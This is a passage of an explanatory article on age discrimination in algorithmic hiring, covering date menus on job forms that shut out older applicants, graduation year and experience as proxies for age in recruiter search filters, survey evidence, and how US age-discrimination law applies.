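# Age Discrimination in Algorithmic Hiring: Graduation-Year Fields, Missing Older Workers in Training Data, and the Law

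## How online hiring works and where age enters it

Age discrimination in algorithmic hiring occurs when employers use software to advertise jobs, collect applications or choose among applicants, and people lose out because of their age. The main US law on this is the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which Congress passed in 1967 and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a federal agency, enforces. The ADEA protects "older workers" aged 40 or over, although many surveys and experiments start at 50 or even 60.

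An online application usually goes into an applicant tracking system, software that employers use to receive, store, search and sort job applications. Most employers license this software from a vendor. The vendor designs the form, the menus and the scoring method, while the employer writes the job description, picks the settings and decides whom to hire. When this process excludes an older applicant, it can be hard to tell whether the vendor or the employer caused it, and the applicant typically sees only a rejection e-mail. The problem became widely known in 2017, when Illinois began to investigate six job sites over forms that would not accept older applicants' dates.

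### One application, from advertisement to decision

Suppose a 58-year-old woman applies for a job as an office manager in late 2026. She was born in 1968, finished her degree in 1990 and went straight to work. Several details in her application reveal her age.

| Item | What it reveals in her case |
|---|---|
| Birth date | Her exact age |
| Graduation year (1990) | About 58, if she finished her degree at 22 |
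| Start of first job (1990) | At least 54, if she began work no earlier than 18 |
| Length of experience (36 years) | The same minimum, even with every date gone |
| Photograph or video | A rough age, at a glance |
| E-mail address at a provider popular in the 1990s | A weak hint of her generation |
| Outdated software skills, employers that no longer exist | Another weak hint |

An applicant can leave out some details that reveal her age, but employers often ask for them. AARP, the American membership organisation for people aged 50 and over, asked job seekers about this in three successive surveys. About half said an employer had asked for their birth date during the application or interview process (53%, then 50%, then 50% again). The share asked for a graduation date rose from 47% to 49% to 53%. The share who volunteered their age or birth date fell from 49% to 26%, then rose to 34%.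 AARP notes that no federal law stops employers from asking.

*Job seekers are using AI to hide their age from recruiters* (Sandle, 2026) describes survey data on applicants who use AI to remove clues to their age or seniority. They worry at least as much about the people who read applications as about the software. But if the woman cuts everything before 2010 to look younger, she also appears to have less than half her actual experience, which is one of her best qualifications.

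Her first contact with the job, if she has one, is an advertisement. Employers pay online platforms to show advertisements to chosen audiences, which the platforms assemble using what they know about their members. On LinkedIn, each member's advertising settings include an entry for "Last graduation year", according to Guideflow's software guide *How to turn on using graduation year data for ads on LinkedIn*. Another Guideflow guide, *How to turn off using age range data for ads on LinkedIn*, places the member's age range under activity and inferred data, which suggests that LinkedIn can assign an age band to a member who never entered a birth date. These settings show that the data exist, not that a given employer narrows its job advertisements by age. But an employer who did so would keep the woman from hearing of the job, so she would not apply and there would be no rejected application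 to count.

An applicant who sees the advertisement then fills in a form or imports a profile, and the software asks for her date of birth, the date of her degree, and the start and end dates of each job. Sometimes the form doesn't offer an older applicant's birth year. HeraldNet reports that Kevin Kusinitz, a New Yorker, lost his job in 2012 at the age of 56 and spent years looking for another. One application asked him to pick his birth year from a menu that, as he remembers it, went back only to the 1970s, though he was born in the 1950s.

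Forms may also contain "kill questions", which accept only yes or no and filter out anyone who gives the wrong answer. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found employers using them at the start of the process. The ICO's *Key findings* gives reasonable examples, such as whether the applicant has the legal right to work in the country or holds a qualification that the job requires. The ICO does not count the result as a decision, reasoning that the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the person. That may be right under data protection law, but whether a kill question raises a concern about age depends on what it asks. An employer could use the same kind of filter with a yes-or-no question about birth year.

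Next a recruiter searches the stored applications, or the profiles on a professional network, by typing in criteria and reading the list that comes back. The woman can fail at this point without anyone rejecting her, because she is missing from the list. Two possible criteria, graduation year and years of experience, are proxies for age, meaning that they reveal or closely track this protected trait. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a 2021 survey by Fuller and colleagues of executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, 88% of whom agreed that qualified candidates drop out of consideration because their résumés do not match the job description exactly. The finding is not about age, and exact matching could help or hurt her, because a long career gives her résumé more terms to match but some of them are outdated.

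Software may score or rank candidates before the recruiter's search, after it or in place of it. It breaks a candidate's résumé into fields (employers, job titles, dates, skills), compares them with the job description or with data on earlier applicants and employees, and produces a score or a rank. The ICO saw employers score written applications and CVs in this way, as well as performance in behavioural games, written answers to interview questions and interview transcripts. Some employers used tools that evaluate the language, tone and content of a candidate's speech in a video interview to predict personality. The ICO saw no employer use AI on biometric data, for example to detect emotions in video interviews. The employers it spoke to were therefore probably not using software that guesses a candidate's age from her face, though a recruiter who watches the video can still guess it.

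In one of the ICO's examples, a company receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate posts and assesses the personality traits of everyone who meets the basic requirements. When software ranks thousands of applicants and a recruiter has time to review only a few hundred, a low rank amounts to a rejection, even if nobody formally rejects the applicant. Age can affect the ranking through any item in the table that the software reads. Nancy LeaMond of AARP told a Senate committee that résumé-scanning algorithms can use "graduation dates or years of experience as proxies for age". The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026) covers a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs make a similar complaint about the screening tools of Workday, a large vendor.

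In principle, a person makes the final decision, and people have their own views about age. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026), 1,725 people with hiring experience compared pairs of invented CVs and chose which candidate they would rather invite to an interview. In some pairs, one candidate was about 60 and the other about 32. For the office assistant job, both had a similar number of years of relevant experience. Older candidates were at a disadvantage, which AI skills on the CV offset partly or fully, depending on the occupation. The participants knew they were in a study and their choices had no real consequences, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the preference than of its size in real hiring. Even so, it gives little reason to think that leaving the final decision to a person removes age from the process.

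People are not always meaningfully involved in hiring decisions. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence from over 30 employers that spoke to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. Its main finding is that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions. It adds that some employers may wrongly believe their tools only support a human decision. The tension between speed and real human involvement was most noticeable when employers rejected candidates.

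Because hiring has several stages, a check on the final result can miss what happened at earlier ones. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, summarises an audit by Galdón-Clavell of a public employment service whose partly automated process had seven stages. The audit covered about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The groups fared equally overall, but the aggregate results masked disparities by age, salary and combinations of traits.

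### How common automated screening is

Published estimates of how many employers use AI range from under a fifth to almost all, mostly because the surveys put different questions to different people. SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, surveyed people in the profession in December 2025. *The State of AI in HR 2026* reports that 39% of respondents' organisations used AI somewhere in human resources and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. SHRM gives the sample as 1,908 professionals in its introduction and 1,722 in its note on method, and it did not weight the answers to match the wider population of employers. Recruiting includes tasks such as scheduling interviews, so the share of organisations that use AI to judge applicants is probably well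 below 27%.

A much larger US Census Bureau survey suggests that overall AI use is modest. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from about 117,000 businesses, with a response rate of around 10%. It reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. These figures are for AI use in general, most commonly in sales and marketing, and not for hiring.

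By contrast, O'Bannon's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* reports a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers in which 65% said that AI rejects applicants before any human review. The survey comes from MyPerfectResume, which sells help with writing résumés and stands to benefit from alarming numbers. But exaggeration may not explain the whole gap. In the 2021 survey of executives, more than 90% of those whose firms had a recruitment management system used it to filter or rank applicants. Such a filter can be as simple as dropping everyone without a degree, which few people would call AI. Large firms also use these tools more and receive more applications, so the share of applications that go through an automated screen must be higher than the share of employers that use one.

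### Intent, and the different ways of losing an older applicant

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait, and the person who complains must prove that the employer did so intentionally. If a manager sees "1990" on a woman's CV, thinks she is too old for the team and turns her down, that is disparate treatment. Disparate impact means that a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group, and no one has to prove intent. If an employer makes every applicant play a timed reaction game, and 80 of 100 applicants under 40 pass but only 40 of 100 applicants aged 40 or over do, the game has a disparate impact even if the employer never thought about age.

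*The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (Ajunwa, 2020) describes a split among legal scholars. Those who write about technology have mostly worried about the improper use of protected traits as variables (disparate treatment), while those who write about employment now focus more on the effect on disadvantaged groups (disparate impact). An employer that deletes the birth-date field has addressed disparate treatment in this sense but may have done nothing about disparate impact, because the graduation year is still in the file. Ajunwa's subject is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, sex and other traits but not age. Courts disagree on how far disparate impact under the ADEA extends to job applicants.

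Hiring software can exclude a 58-year-old applicant in four main ways, which involve quite different amounts of intent. The crudest is a menu of years that does not go back far enough to include her dates. A programmer starts the menu at some convenient year, perhaps without thinking about who was born before it. The programmer probably has no hostility toward older people, but the applicant cannot submit the form truthfully.

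A proxy used as a filter is harder to judge. A recruiter who keeps only candidates with degrees from 2015 or later may want recent training, or may want young people and prefer not to say so. The filter setting and the resulting list of candidates are the same in both cases, so any dispute will be about the recruiter's motive, which the software's settings alone cannot establish.

There is much less to argue about when a rule explicitly uses age. If an employer limits an advertisement to people under 45, or software rejects everyone over 55, somebody chose that age limit. The employer may still offer a reason for the rule, but can hardly deny that it concerned age.

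The last way age can enter is through a pattern the model learns from data, possibly without anyone at the firm intending or knowing it. Ajunwa gives an example involving sex. Amazon's engineers built 500 computer models that picked out some 50,000 key terms from past candidates' résumés, most of them from men. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and filtered out graduates of two women-only colleges, although no one had told it to. If a firm's past hires were mostly in their twenties, its model could likewise favour whatever young hires have in common, perhaps a recent degree or a short list of jobs. Ajunwa proposes, for Title VII, that an employer's failure to audit its hiring system for disparate impact and correct any it finds should count as initial evidence of intent to discriminate.

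## Online forms that would not accept older applicants' dates

The Illinois investigation began when a 70-year-old man complained to the office of Lisa Madigan, then the state's attorney general, that he could not use a résumé-building tool on a job-search service. Farrell explains in *The Problem With Job Boards for Older Job Seekers* that the tool made users pick the year of their college graduation or first job from a menu, which went back only to 1980. The man was about 33 that year, so he could not answer truthfully unless he had graduated unusually late.

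On 2 March 2017 Madigan announced letters to six companies: Beyond.com, CareerBuilder, Indeed, Ladders, Monster Worldwide and Vault. Her office had found one company whose users could not enter any education or employment date before 1980, "barring anyone who is older than 52" from full use of the service. Menus on other sites began at years between 1950 and 1970. According to the office, these practices potentially violated the ADEA and the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's general law against discrimination. The office's Civil Rights Bureau took up the inquiry. Vogeler writes in *Age Discrimination Is Built Into Some Job Search Websites* that the office asked the companies for all documents explaining how they had chosen the earliest year.

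Madigan argued that many people now work into their 70s and 80s, so a site that bars them harms the economy as well as the applicants. Employment figures give her argument some support. Gossett (2017) notes in *IL Attorney General Says Job Search Sites May Be Age-Discriminating* that nearly 20% of Americans over 65 were working, more than at any time since the early 1960s.

Gossett collected some of the companies' first replies, as did Sullivan (2017) in *Software at online job sites can block older applicants*. Ina Jaffe of NPR, the American public radio network, questioned the companies again for a report that aired on 28 March, and Farrell summarises their answers.

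| Company | First reply | Reply to NPR |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond.com | Had not received the letter; discrimination "has no part in the hiring process" | Had corrected the problem |
| CareerBuilder | Was fixing an "unfortunate oversight" | Had corrected the problem |
| Indeed | None at first | Its menu went back to 1900 |
| Ladders | Had not received the letter; did not restrict dates | Had no such limit |
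| Monster | None at first | No comment |
| Vault | None at first | NPR could not reach the company |

The answers are hard to check because the announcement, as Sullivan quotes it, mentioned only "a company" with a 1980 limit and "other sites" with earlier ones. Indeed's position is especially unclear. StaffingHub, a trade publication that cites SHRM, reports that both Indeed and CareerBuilder widened their menus and regretted the errors. Indeed may have described its updated menu to NPR, in which case both accounts are true.

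The Attorney General's office does not appear to have announced a finding, settlement or lawsuit, though later writers have sometimes described the case as if it had. In *Prepared Testimony of Professor Ifeoma Ajunwa*, Ajunwa (2020) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the investigation revealed design features that dissuaded older applicants, in violation of the ADEA. But her sources for this are the letters that opened the inquiry and the NPR report, and the office itself alleged only a potential violation.

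### How a date field stops an application

A menu that begins in 1980 shuts out an applicant who needs an earlier year only when the form requires the date and offers no other way past the field.

If the 58-year-old office manager from the previous section graduated in 1990, she cannot enter her year in a menu that begins in 2000. When she leaves the required field blank and tries to continue, the software shows her the same page again with an error message. The message will probably say that the section is incomplete, but it will not explain that the menu omits her graduation year. She may well conclude that the site is broken or that she is doing something wrong.

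A text box for the year can have the same effect as a list that starts too late if the software rejects any year before a set limit. The applicant then learns about the limit only after she has typed her answer.

Most of the companies argued, in effect, that their forms lacked one of the conditions needed to lock someone out. Ladders told Gossett that it did not ask for a graduation year, "to combat age discrimination", and that its work-history section was optional. Indeed pointed to the length of its menu. According to Vogeler, some companies said that users could enter any year by hand. On one site, where the list of college years began in 1956, Sullivan found that a job seeker could upload a résumé instead. Such alternatives help only the applicants who notice them. The Attorney General's office maintained that the sites "require job seekers to input dates" of past work and education.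 Whether a particular site really locked people out depends on which of these descriptions fits it, and the office could have settled that by publishing what it found.

A form can accept any date but still require one. AARP's *Age Discrimination Goes Online*, written for the fiftieth anniversary of the ADEA, describes applications that cannot be submitted without a birth date. An older applicant can complete such a form, but only by disclosing her exact age.

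Employers have a practical reason for wanting dates in fixed fields. In her House testimony, Ajunwa traces the change to the late 1990s, when employers put simplified applications online and began to manage them with applicant tracking software. Vacancies that used to draw 20 applications drew hundreds within minutes. A recruiter can quickly sort that many applications by year only if every applicant enters the year in the same format.

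A faulty form does less harm when applicants have another way to apply. Peter Cappelli, who studies human resources at the Wharton School, told Farrell that getting a job through one of the big portals is "such a low probability event" for anyone, and Farrell advises older job seekers to rely on their contacts. On that view, an applicant whom Monster or Vault shut out in 2017 lost fairly little. The advice is less useful to someone who wants a job in a shop. Ajunwa (2021), in *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems*, reports that the top twenty companies in the Fortune 500, mostly large retail and commerce firms, hire almost exclusively through online platforms, so a person blocked by the form there can't apply on paper instead.

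### Which ages a limit excludes

The age of 52 in the Illinois announcement follows from a short sum:

excluded age = current year − earliest year + age at the first entry

Subtracting the earliest year a form accepts from the current year, then adding the applicant's age at the first entry, gives the greatest age at which a person can still answer truthfully. The form shuts out everyone older. With a limit of 1980 in 2017, that age is 2017 − 1980 + 15 = 52. The office's figure therefore fits someone whose first entry dates from age 15, when many Americans are in their first year of high school or take a first job. With a limit of 1950, the age is 2017 − 1950 + 15 = 82. The limits the office found thus ranged from one that shut out a large part of the workforce to one that very few job seekers would have noticed.

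The oldest age a form can accept depends heavily on the last term of the sum, the applicant's age at the first date required. That age is higher if the form asks only about college or lets people leave out early jobs. For someone who can omit everything before a degree at 22, the 1980 limit gives 2017 − 1980 + 22 = 59. People aged 53 to 59 were therefore shut out only if the site required their schooling or earliest jobs. The 70-year-old who complained would have been shut out either way.

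| Earliest year | 2017, first entry at 15 | 2017, first entry at 22 | 2026, first entry at 15 | 2026, first entry at 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 52 | 59 | 61 | 68 |
| 1970 | 62 | 69 | 71 | 78 |
| 1956 | 76 | 83 | 85 | 92 |
| 1950 | 82 | 89 | 91 | 98 |

The right-hand columns show what happens if the form is left unchanged for nine years. A fixed limit of 1980 excludes people over 61 in 2026, and by 2045 it will affect only those over 80. It excludes people born before 1965 for as long as they look for work, so it affects fewer applicants as they retire, even if no one corrects the form.

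A rolling list offers, say, the current year and the 37 years before it. In 2017 it begins in 1980, like the fixed list. But the current year cancels out of the sum, leaving the length of the list plus the age at the first entry, which is 37 + 15 = 52 every year. The office manager, born in 1968, can always enter her dates on a list fixed to start in 1980. On the rolling list, she can enter her 1990 degree and 1990 job only until the end of 2027. In January 2028, the year she turns 60, the list begins in 1991 and both dates disappear. This happens without anyone deciding it, and a programmer may well prefer a rolling list because it needs no updating.

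Ladders acknowledged that its optional work history section had a rolling limit of 50 years, so a person over 68 who started work at 18 could not enter their first job but could still apply. It added that it advises job seekers not to discuss work from more than twenty years ago, so it evidently thought a shorter history helped older applicants, and it may. But an applicant who chooses to leave out jobs from the 1970s is in a different position from one who cannot continue because the form does not offer those dates.

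Some menus start much later than 1980. Ajunwa describes a man of 53 who applies for a job that requires a degree and finds that the menu of graduation years goes back only to 2000. She presents him as an imagined case that reflects real experiences, and cites a March 2017 blog post by Patricia Barnes, who writes about age discrimination. *Testimony of Dr. Ifeoma Ajunwa*, given to the EEOC early in 2023, cites the same post for the story of a man in Massachusetts whose graduation year was missing from a menu. The two men are probably the same person. If the year was 2017, someone who graduated at 22 in 2000 would have been 39, so the menu excluded people from about the age of 40, when the ADEA begins to protect them. A menu that goes back to 1950 excludes far fewer applicants, so it would be a mistake to treat all such menus as equally serious.

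A menu of birth years is harsher still, because even applicants willing to omit part of their careers must give a birth year. Kevin Kusinitz, the New Yorker in the previous section, remembered a menu that went back only to the 1970s. If it began in 1970, it shut out everyone over 47 in 2017.

The number of forms with limits like these is unknown. AARP wrote at the time that many online applications used menus going back only to the 1980s, but gave no count. The examples that reporters and scholars cite come mostly from 2017 or earlier, and Ajunwa was still using the Massachusetts case six years later. Employers and vendors may have fixed their forms after the Illinois letters, or nobody may have looked since. Anyone can check by opening a form and scrolling to the bottom of the menu.

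### What applicants do next, and what the employer's records show

An applicant who cannot find her year has a few options, and each of them leaves something different in the employer's database.

An applicant whose date the form rejects can give up. Ajunwa writes that the system then "may not retain any record" of the attempt, and in her evidence to the EEOC she makes the stronger claim that most automated hiring systems keep none. She supports this with a general reference to *Weapons of Math Destruction*, Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book on harmful algorithms, so it is uncertain how common the practice is. The claim is still plausible because, although a site may count the visit in its traffic statistics, a recruiter sees only submitted applications.

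A discriminatory form can look fair in an employer's records because they omit the people it blocked. Suppose that 100 people under 40 and 100 older workers try to apply for a job, and the form stops 50 of the older ones. The employer then interviews 20 of the younger applicants and 10 of the 50 remaining older ones. Its records show that it interviewed 20% of each group, but it interviewed only 10% of the older workers who tried to apply. An auditor working from the employer's database cannot find this difference, and a model trained on the same database would learn from a pool of applicants younger than the real one.

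An applicant whose graduation year the form rejects must enter a false one or give up on the application. If the 70-year-old in Illinois had chosen 1980, a recruiter who assumed that he graduated at 22 would have thought he was 59. The 53-year-old who chooses 2000 would appear to be 39, a year too young for the ADEA to protect him. A later bias test that estimated ages from graduation years would also count him as a younger applicant. The false date may get him an interview, but if the employer checks his degree, it will have a defensible reason to reject him.

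When an online form rejects dates before 1980, an older applicant can leave out anything earlier, if the form allows it. What she enters is true, but the employer can't tell whether she began work in 1980 or already had ten years of experience by then.

Finally, she can upload a résumé, as on the site that Sullivan tried. The document keeps her true dates, but the database may not. If the software stores the résumé and leaves the date fields empty, a recruiter who searches by those fields will not find her. If it copies the dates into those fields, the same date limit may apply again, and the software may discard her 1990 degree after she has left the form, so she would see no error message. A vendor could check for this by uploading a résumé with old dates and looking at which dates reach the database.

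### Oversight or design

CareerBuilder's explanation that the limit was an oversight is easy to believe. A menu beginning in 1950 would be a poor way to keep older workers off a website, since in 2017 it affected hardly anyone under 82. The limits also varied widely between sites, which fits carelessness better than a policy. Job sites have little to gain by turning candidates away, because they earn their money from employers who want to reach them. Two or three of the six companies said they had corrected their menus within weeks.

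The quick repair also suggests that the companies could have offered a longer list of years from the beginning. A single test with a 60-year-old user would have shown them that they needed it. At the company with the 1980 limit, either nobody ran that test or nobody acted on the result. The menus changed only after a complaint to a state prosecutor. An oversight of this kind is unintended, but it still depends on picturing the ordinary user as young.

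The Illinois case does not show that employers can use automated hiring intentionally to exclude people, although Ajunwa's House testimony cites it for that purpose. No published document suggests that anyone chose 1980 to keep older people out, but the documents the Attorney General requested might. On present evidence, the companies' account of their motives is more likely.

But her main argument does not depend on motive. The first problem she finds in hiring platforms is that their design lets them "discreetly eliminate applicants from protected categories without retaining a record". A menu does this whether its author was hostile or careless. In *The Rise of Platform Authoritarianism* (2018), which is mostly about job advertisements on Facebook, she calls the underlying condition "platform authoritarianism", meaning that job seekers must deal with a platform entirely on its own terms,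 with no guarantee that those terms are lawful. An applicant in 1995 who found no suitable box on a paper form could write "1949" in the margin for a clerk to read, which an online form does not allow.

The best evidence that forms block applicants in this way concerns caregivers rather than older workers. In her EEOC testimony, Ajunwa describes a field experiment in which she and a co-author applied for part-time work at a major retailer. The form would not let them submit the application until they declared unlimited availability, which shuts out people who look after children or relatives and so falls more heavily on women. Because they encountered the obstacle themselves, the evidence does not depend on an applicant's recollection. Like the Illinois menus, the form had a required field with a restricted set of answers, and applicants could not continue without choosing one. The restriction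 was also harder to excuse as an oversight, since an employer that advertises part-time work has presumably thought about hours.

As a remedy, Ajunwa proposes a new legal claim, which she calls discrimination per se. An applicant would only have to point to a feature of the hiring system that seems egregiously discriminatory. The employer would then have to prove with audit statistics that the feature has no disparate impact. An earliest-year limit is close to an ideal case for such a claim, because an applicant can show it to a judge without access to the employer's data. But Ajunwa frames the claim as an addition to Title VII, so lawmakers or courts would have to extend it to the ADEA before it could help the man in Massachusetts.

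The proposal would also achieve little if the employer could respond with statistics about completed applications only. In the example above, the employer would win by producing its two equal figures of 20%. To address this, Ajunwa separately recommends that the EEOC advise employers to design their systems to keep full records of attempted as well as completed applications. She would base this on the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the federal rules for judging employment tests, which do not themselves apply to age claims. Employers would need to handle these records carefully, since a half-finished form contains personal data about someone who decided not to send it. Even a count of how many people left the form at each field would be useful, because the employer could investigate if unusually many left at the graduation year.

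## Graduation year as a stand-in for age

An employer whose form accepts a 58-year-old's dates can work out roughly how old she is. Americans who go straight from high school to a four-year degree usually finish at about 22, so anyone who knows a person's graduation year can estimate her age:

estimated age = current year − graduation year + 22

For the office manager with the 1990 degree, this gives 2026 − 1990 + 22 = 58, her real age. By the same formula, someone who graduated at 22 and is 40 in 2026 finished in 2008. Without entering an age, a recruiter who keeps only candidates with degrees from 2009 or later therefore excludes people who graduated at 22 and are now about 40 or older, the age at which ADEA protection begins.

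Programmer Juan Ramirez automated the estimate in his spare time. *The Rise and Fall of Age-Insight* describes his browser extension, which displayed an estimated age on each LinkedIn profile the user visited. Its algorithm, which Ramirez called fairly simple, started from the graduation year and adjusted the guess using the member's name, work experience and number of jobs. Within ten days of its release, people were worrying that recruiters would use it to discriminate, although recruiters can do most of the calculation in their heads.

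### Whom the estimate gets wrong

The estimate is off by the difference between 22 and the person's actual age at graduation. A man who finished at 35 will look 13 years younger than he is for the rest of his career. Few people finish a first degree much before 22, but people can finish one at any later age, so nearly all the errors make people look too young. An early graduation year is therefore much better evidence of age than a recent one. Someone with a degree from 1990 is almost certainly in their mid-fifties or older, but someone with a degree from 2020 could be 28 or 60.

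The table applies the sum to four people who are all 58 in 2026.

| Education | Year on the profile | Estimated age |
|---|---|---|
| Degree at 22 | 1990 | 58 |
| First degree at 40 | 2008 | 40 |
| Degree at 22 and a master's at 48, lists only the master's | 2016 | 32 |
| High school only, finished at 18 | 1986 | 62, or 58 if the recruiter adds 18 instead of 22 |

The last row is the one common case in which the calculation can make someone look too old, because it treats a high-school graduation year as a college one. If a person without a degree lists no school, a recruiter can estimate their age only from their work history.

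A graduation-year filter is most likely to exclude older workers who finished their education young. It lets through some who studied late or went back to college, and an employer could point to them as proof that the filter does not exclude older people.

Hill (2026), in *‘Résumé Botox’ Is The New Job Search Strategy*, reports that workers are using AI to hide their age on résumés and LinkedIn profiles, the practice that Sandle described. Many job seekers had already begun to leave out details of their work history. In the three AARP surveys described earlier, the share who volunteered how long they had spent in previous jobs fell from 76% to 60%, then rose to 67%. Removing a graduation year stops recruiters from using it to calculate age, but younger applicants have less reason to remove theirs, so a recruiter may start to treat a missing year as a sign of age.

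### How often employers ask for the dates

Many people publish their graduation year on a professional profile. Employers ask others for it, though some states now restrict the question. In a discussion that SHRM followed up, a woman called Ellen said that she lost her job as a hospital department manager in her late forties. She said her phone calls with hiring managers would go well, but she heard nothing more after filling in the online application, which always asked for a birth date or a high-school or college graduation date. Her account doesn't prove that the dates were the reason, but the order of events would make most people suspicious.

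Like her, about half of the job seekers in the three AARP surveys reported such requests. The surveys ran from March 2022 to October 2023, and each included between 1,340 and 1,455 people who were working or looking for work. They came from a panel that NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, designed to represent American households with someone over 50. The percentages apply only to the job seekers. If they made up about a third of each sample, chance alone could explain the rise from 47% to 53% in requests for a graduation date.

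The wording of the question makes a larger difference. AARP (2019) asked workers in Oregon whether an employer had requested their "birth date, graduation date(s), or any other age-related information" during an application in the past two years. Of the 307 who had applied for a job, 62% said yes. The figure was 70% in a national AARP poll of 2,914 people in late 2019, which also covered any age-related information but included requests made in interviews. Both figures are compatible with the later ones. If 50% of job seekers report being asked for a birth date and 53% for a graduation date, the share asked for at least one could be anywhere from 53% to 100%.

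The national poll included people as young as 25, so employers evidently ask applicants of all ages these questions, as they would if the questions were on a standard form. Being asked is therefore weak evidence that an employer wants to exclude older people. None of the surveys separates requests on the first form from those made late in the process, when an employer may need a birth date for a background check.

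More recent figures are less useful. AARP surveyed 1,656 workers aged 50 and over in the summer of 2025, and 37% reported subtle age discrimination in a job search, up from 30% a year earlier. Its summary gives no figure for requests for dates. CPA Practice Advisor, an accounting news site, reports on a résumé company's June 2026 survey, in which 40.7% of older job seekers said interviewers had asked them age-related questions, directly or indirectly. That survey concerns interviews, and an "indirect" question could be almost anything.

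AARP's *Can Employers Ask Your Age on Job Applications?* reports that 67% of 1,102 surveyed adults aged 50 and over would support a federal ban on asking for birth or graduation dates in initial applications.

### What recruiters can filter by

Once a graduation year is in a database, recruiters can search by it. Skylead, a software company, describes a "Year of graduation" filter in LinkedIn Recruiter, LinkedIn's paid tool for searching its members. The filter accepts a single year or a range and uses the end date a member has entered for each school. Boolean Strings, a website that trains recruiters, also lists typed commands that search for the year a member started or finished college. Both accounts come from outside LinkedIn, but they are consistent with each other.

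The filters are most explicit on Handshake, a recruiting site for students and recent graduates. An employer with a premium account chooses new graduates, interns, recent graduates or a custom group, and Handshake then selects class years for that group. The employer can change them or enter its own dates in fields labelled "Graduating After" and "Graduating Before". Handshake says employers without a premium account can also filter by school year and graduation date, but only at schools that have approved them. It describes the recent-graduate option as a way to find people "with limited work experience". The instructions warn employers that choosing a degree type may exclude suitable profiles, but they don't give the same warning about graduation dates.

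Handshake also uses graduation date outside searches, as one of the job qualifications it considers when picking an employer's "Top matches". It prompts employers who have entered no qualifications to add some. Hunter explains in *I found a job ad posted in Handshake, but I cannot apply* that a recruiter's criteria, often including graduation date, may let students see a job but not apply for it. Hunter suggests trying the employer's own website, but notes that the job's requirements would be the same.

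Canvas, whose software universities use to run their courses, has a service called Talent Match with a "Grad Year" filter. Canvas suggests the filter to employers looking for students about to graduate or for "candidates with a few years of experience", using graduation year as a measure of experience.

Indeed is not confirmed to offer a graduation-year filter. It lists location, availability, recent activity and years of experience as examples of filters in Smart Sourcing, its subscription service for finding candidates, so there may be other filters.

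The documentation for SeekOut, another search tool, is also unclear about whether recruiters can filter by graduation year. SeekOut's *Experience and Education Filters* mentions graduation year in its introduction, but its instructions cover only school, degree and major. A recruiter has little need for a separate graduation-year filter, though, because SeekOut calculates "years of experience" by counting the years since a candidate finished college.

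### A search, step by step

Suppose a recruiter uses LinkedIn Recruiter to find an office manager. She enters the job title and city, and the software returns 300 profiles. She limits the graduation year to 2012 or later, which leaves 140. She reads the first 40 and writes to 10 of them.

The 58-year-old, whose profile lists 1990 as her graduation year, is among the 160 people excluded at the second step. Because recruiters use these searches to approach people who have not applied, she will probably never learn that there was a vacancy.

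Searches by date normally skip blanks, but Boolean Strings found in February 2022 that a LinkedIn search by education dates included people who had entered no dates. It also found that LinkedIn does not tie the dates to a school or degree, so a search for one school and a range of years returned people who had studied there but earned a different degree in those years. By that logic, the woman could get back onto the list by deleting her graduation year, 1990, or by keeping it and adding a bookkeeping course she finished in 2019.

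LinkedIn may have changed this since 2022, and other software may treat blanks differently. Handshake bases its results on the education details candidates have made available. Its warning about degree types suggests that an empty field can count against a candidate there, but the warning doesn't cover missing dates. An applicant who deletes her graduation year may therefore become easier to find on one site and disappear from the results on another, and she has no way to check.

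### Minimum and maximum experience

A recruiter who never filters by graduation year can get nearly the same result by filtering on years of experience, especially on SeekOut, which counts those years from college graduation. In 2026, a maximum of ten years there keeps people who finished college in 2016 or later. The office manager has 36 years of experience by this count, and would still have 36 if she had spent ten of them at home with her children. A woman of the same age who had worked since she was 18 but finished her first degree at 40 would have only 18 years of experience.

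SeekOut's two help pages give different ways to calculate years of experience for people without a degree. One counts from high-school graduation, and the other, *Years of Experience Filter*, counts from the first job. In 2026, a woman who graduated from high school in 1986 and began work in 1990 has 40 years of experience by the first method and 36 by the second.

*YOE in LinkedIn Recruiter Demystified* (2022), also from Boolean Strings, traces an oddity in LinkedIn's experience filters to rounding. Seven months at a company count as a year, and a search for people with more than one year of experience returns some who have worked for eight months. If the same rule applies at the top of a range, a ten-year maximum would include someone with ten years and five months of experience but exclude someone with ten years and seven months.

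These details matter only near the limit. For older workers, it matters much more whether the limit is a minimum or a maximum. A minimum of five years excludes people who have just started work, most of whom are young, and an employer can usually explain what it expects applicants to have learned in that time. A maximum of ten years excludes everyone over 32 who began at 22 and worked without a break. A 40-year-old who has worked without a break passes only if she began at 30 or later. Someone with fifteen years' experience can normally do what someone with ten can, so the employer needs a reason other than ability for rejecting her.

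Recruiters may set a maximum for experience without thinking of it as one. A slider for years of experience has two ends, so a recruiter who wants "about five years" and sets it to between three and seven excludes most people over 30. The job site Indeed says its AI-written summaries point out candidates an employer should not overlook, such as someone with four years of experience when the job asks for five. Such summaries could also reduce the effect of a maximum by pointing out someone with twenty years.

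Some employers write the limit into the advertisement. AARP's *Age Bias That's Barred by Law Appears in Thousands of Job Listings* quotes a LinkedIn posting that offers an opportunity "for a recent college graduate" and another for a "digital native", meaning someone who grew up with computers. A 50-year-old who graduated last spring fits the first description, but most 50-year-olds would take it to mean someone young and not apply.

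### Employers' reasons, and other ways to meet them

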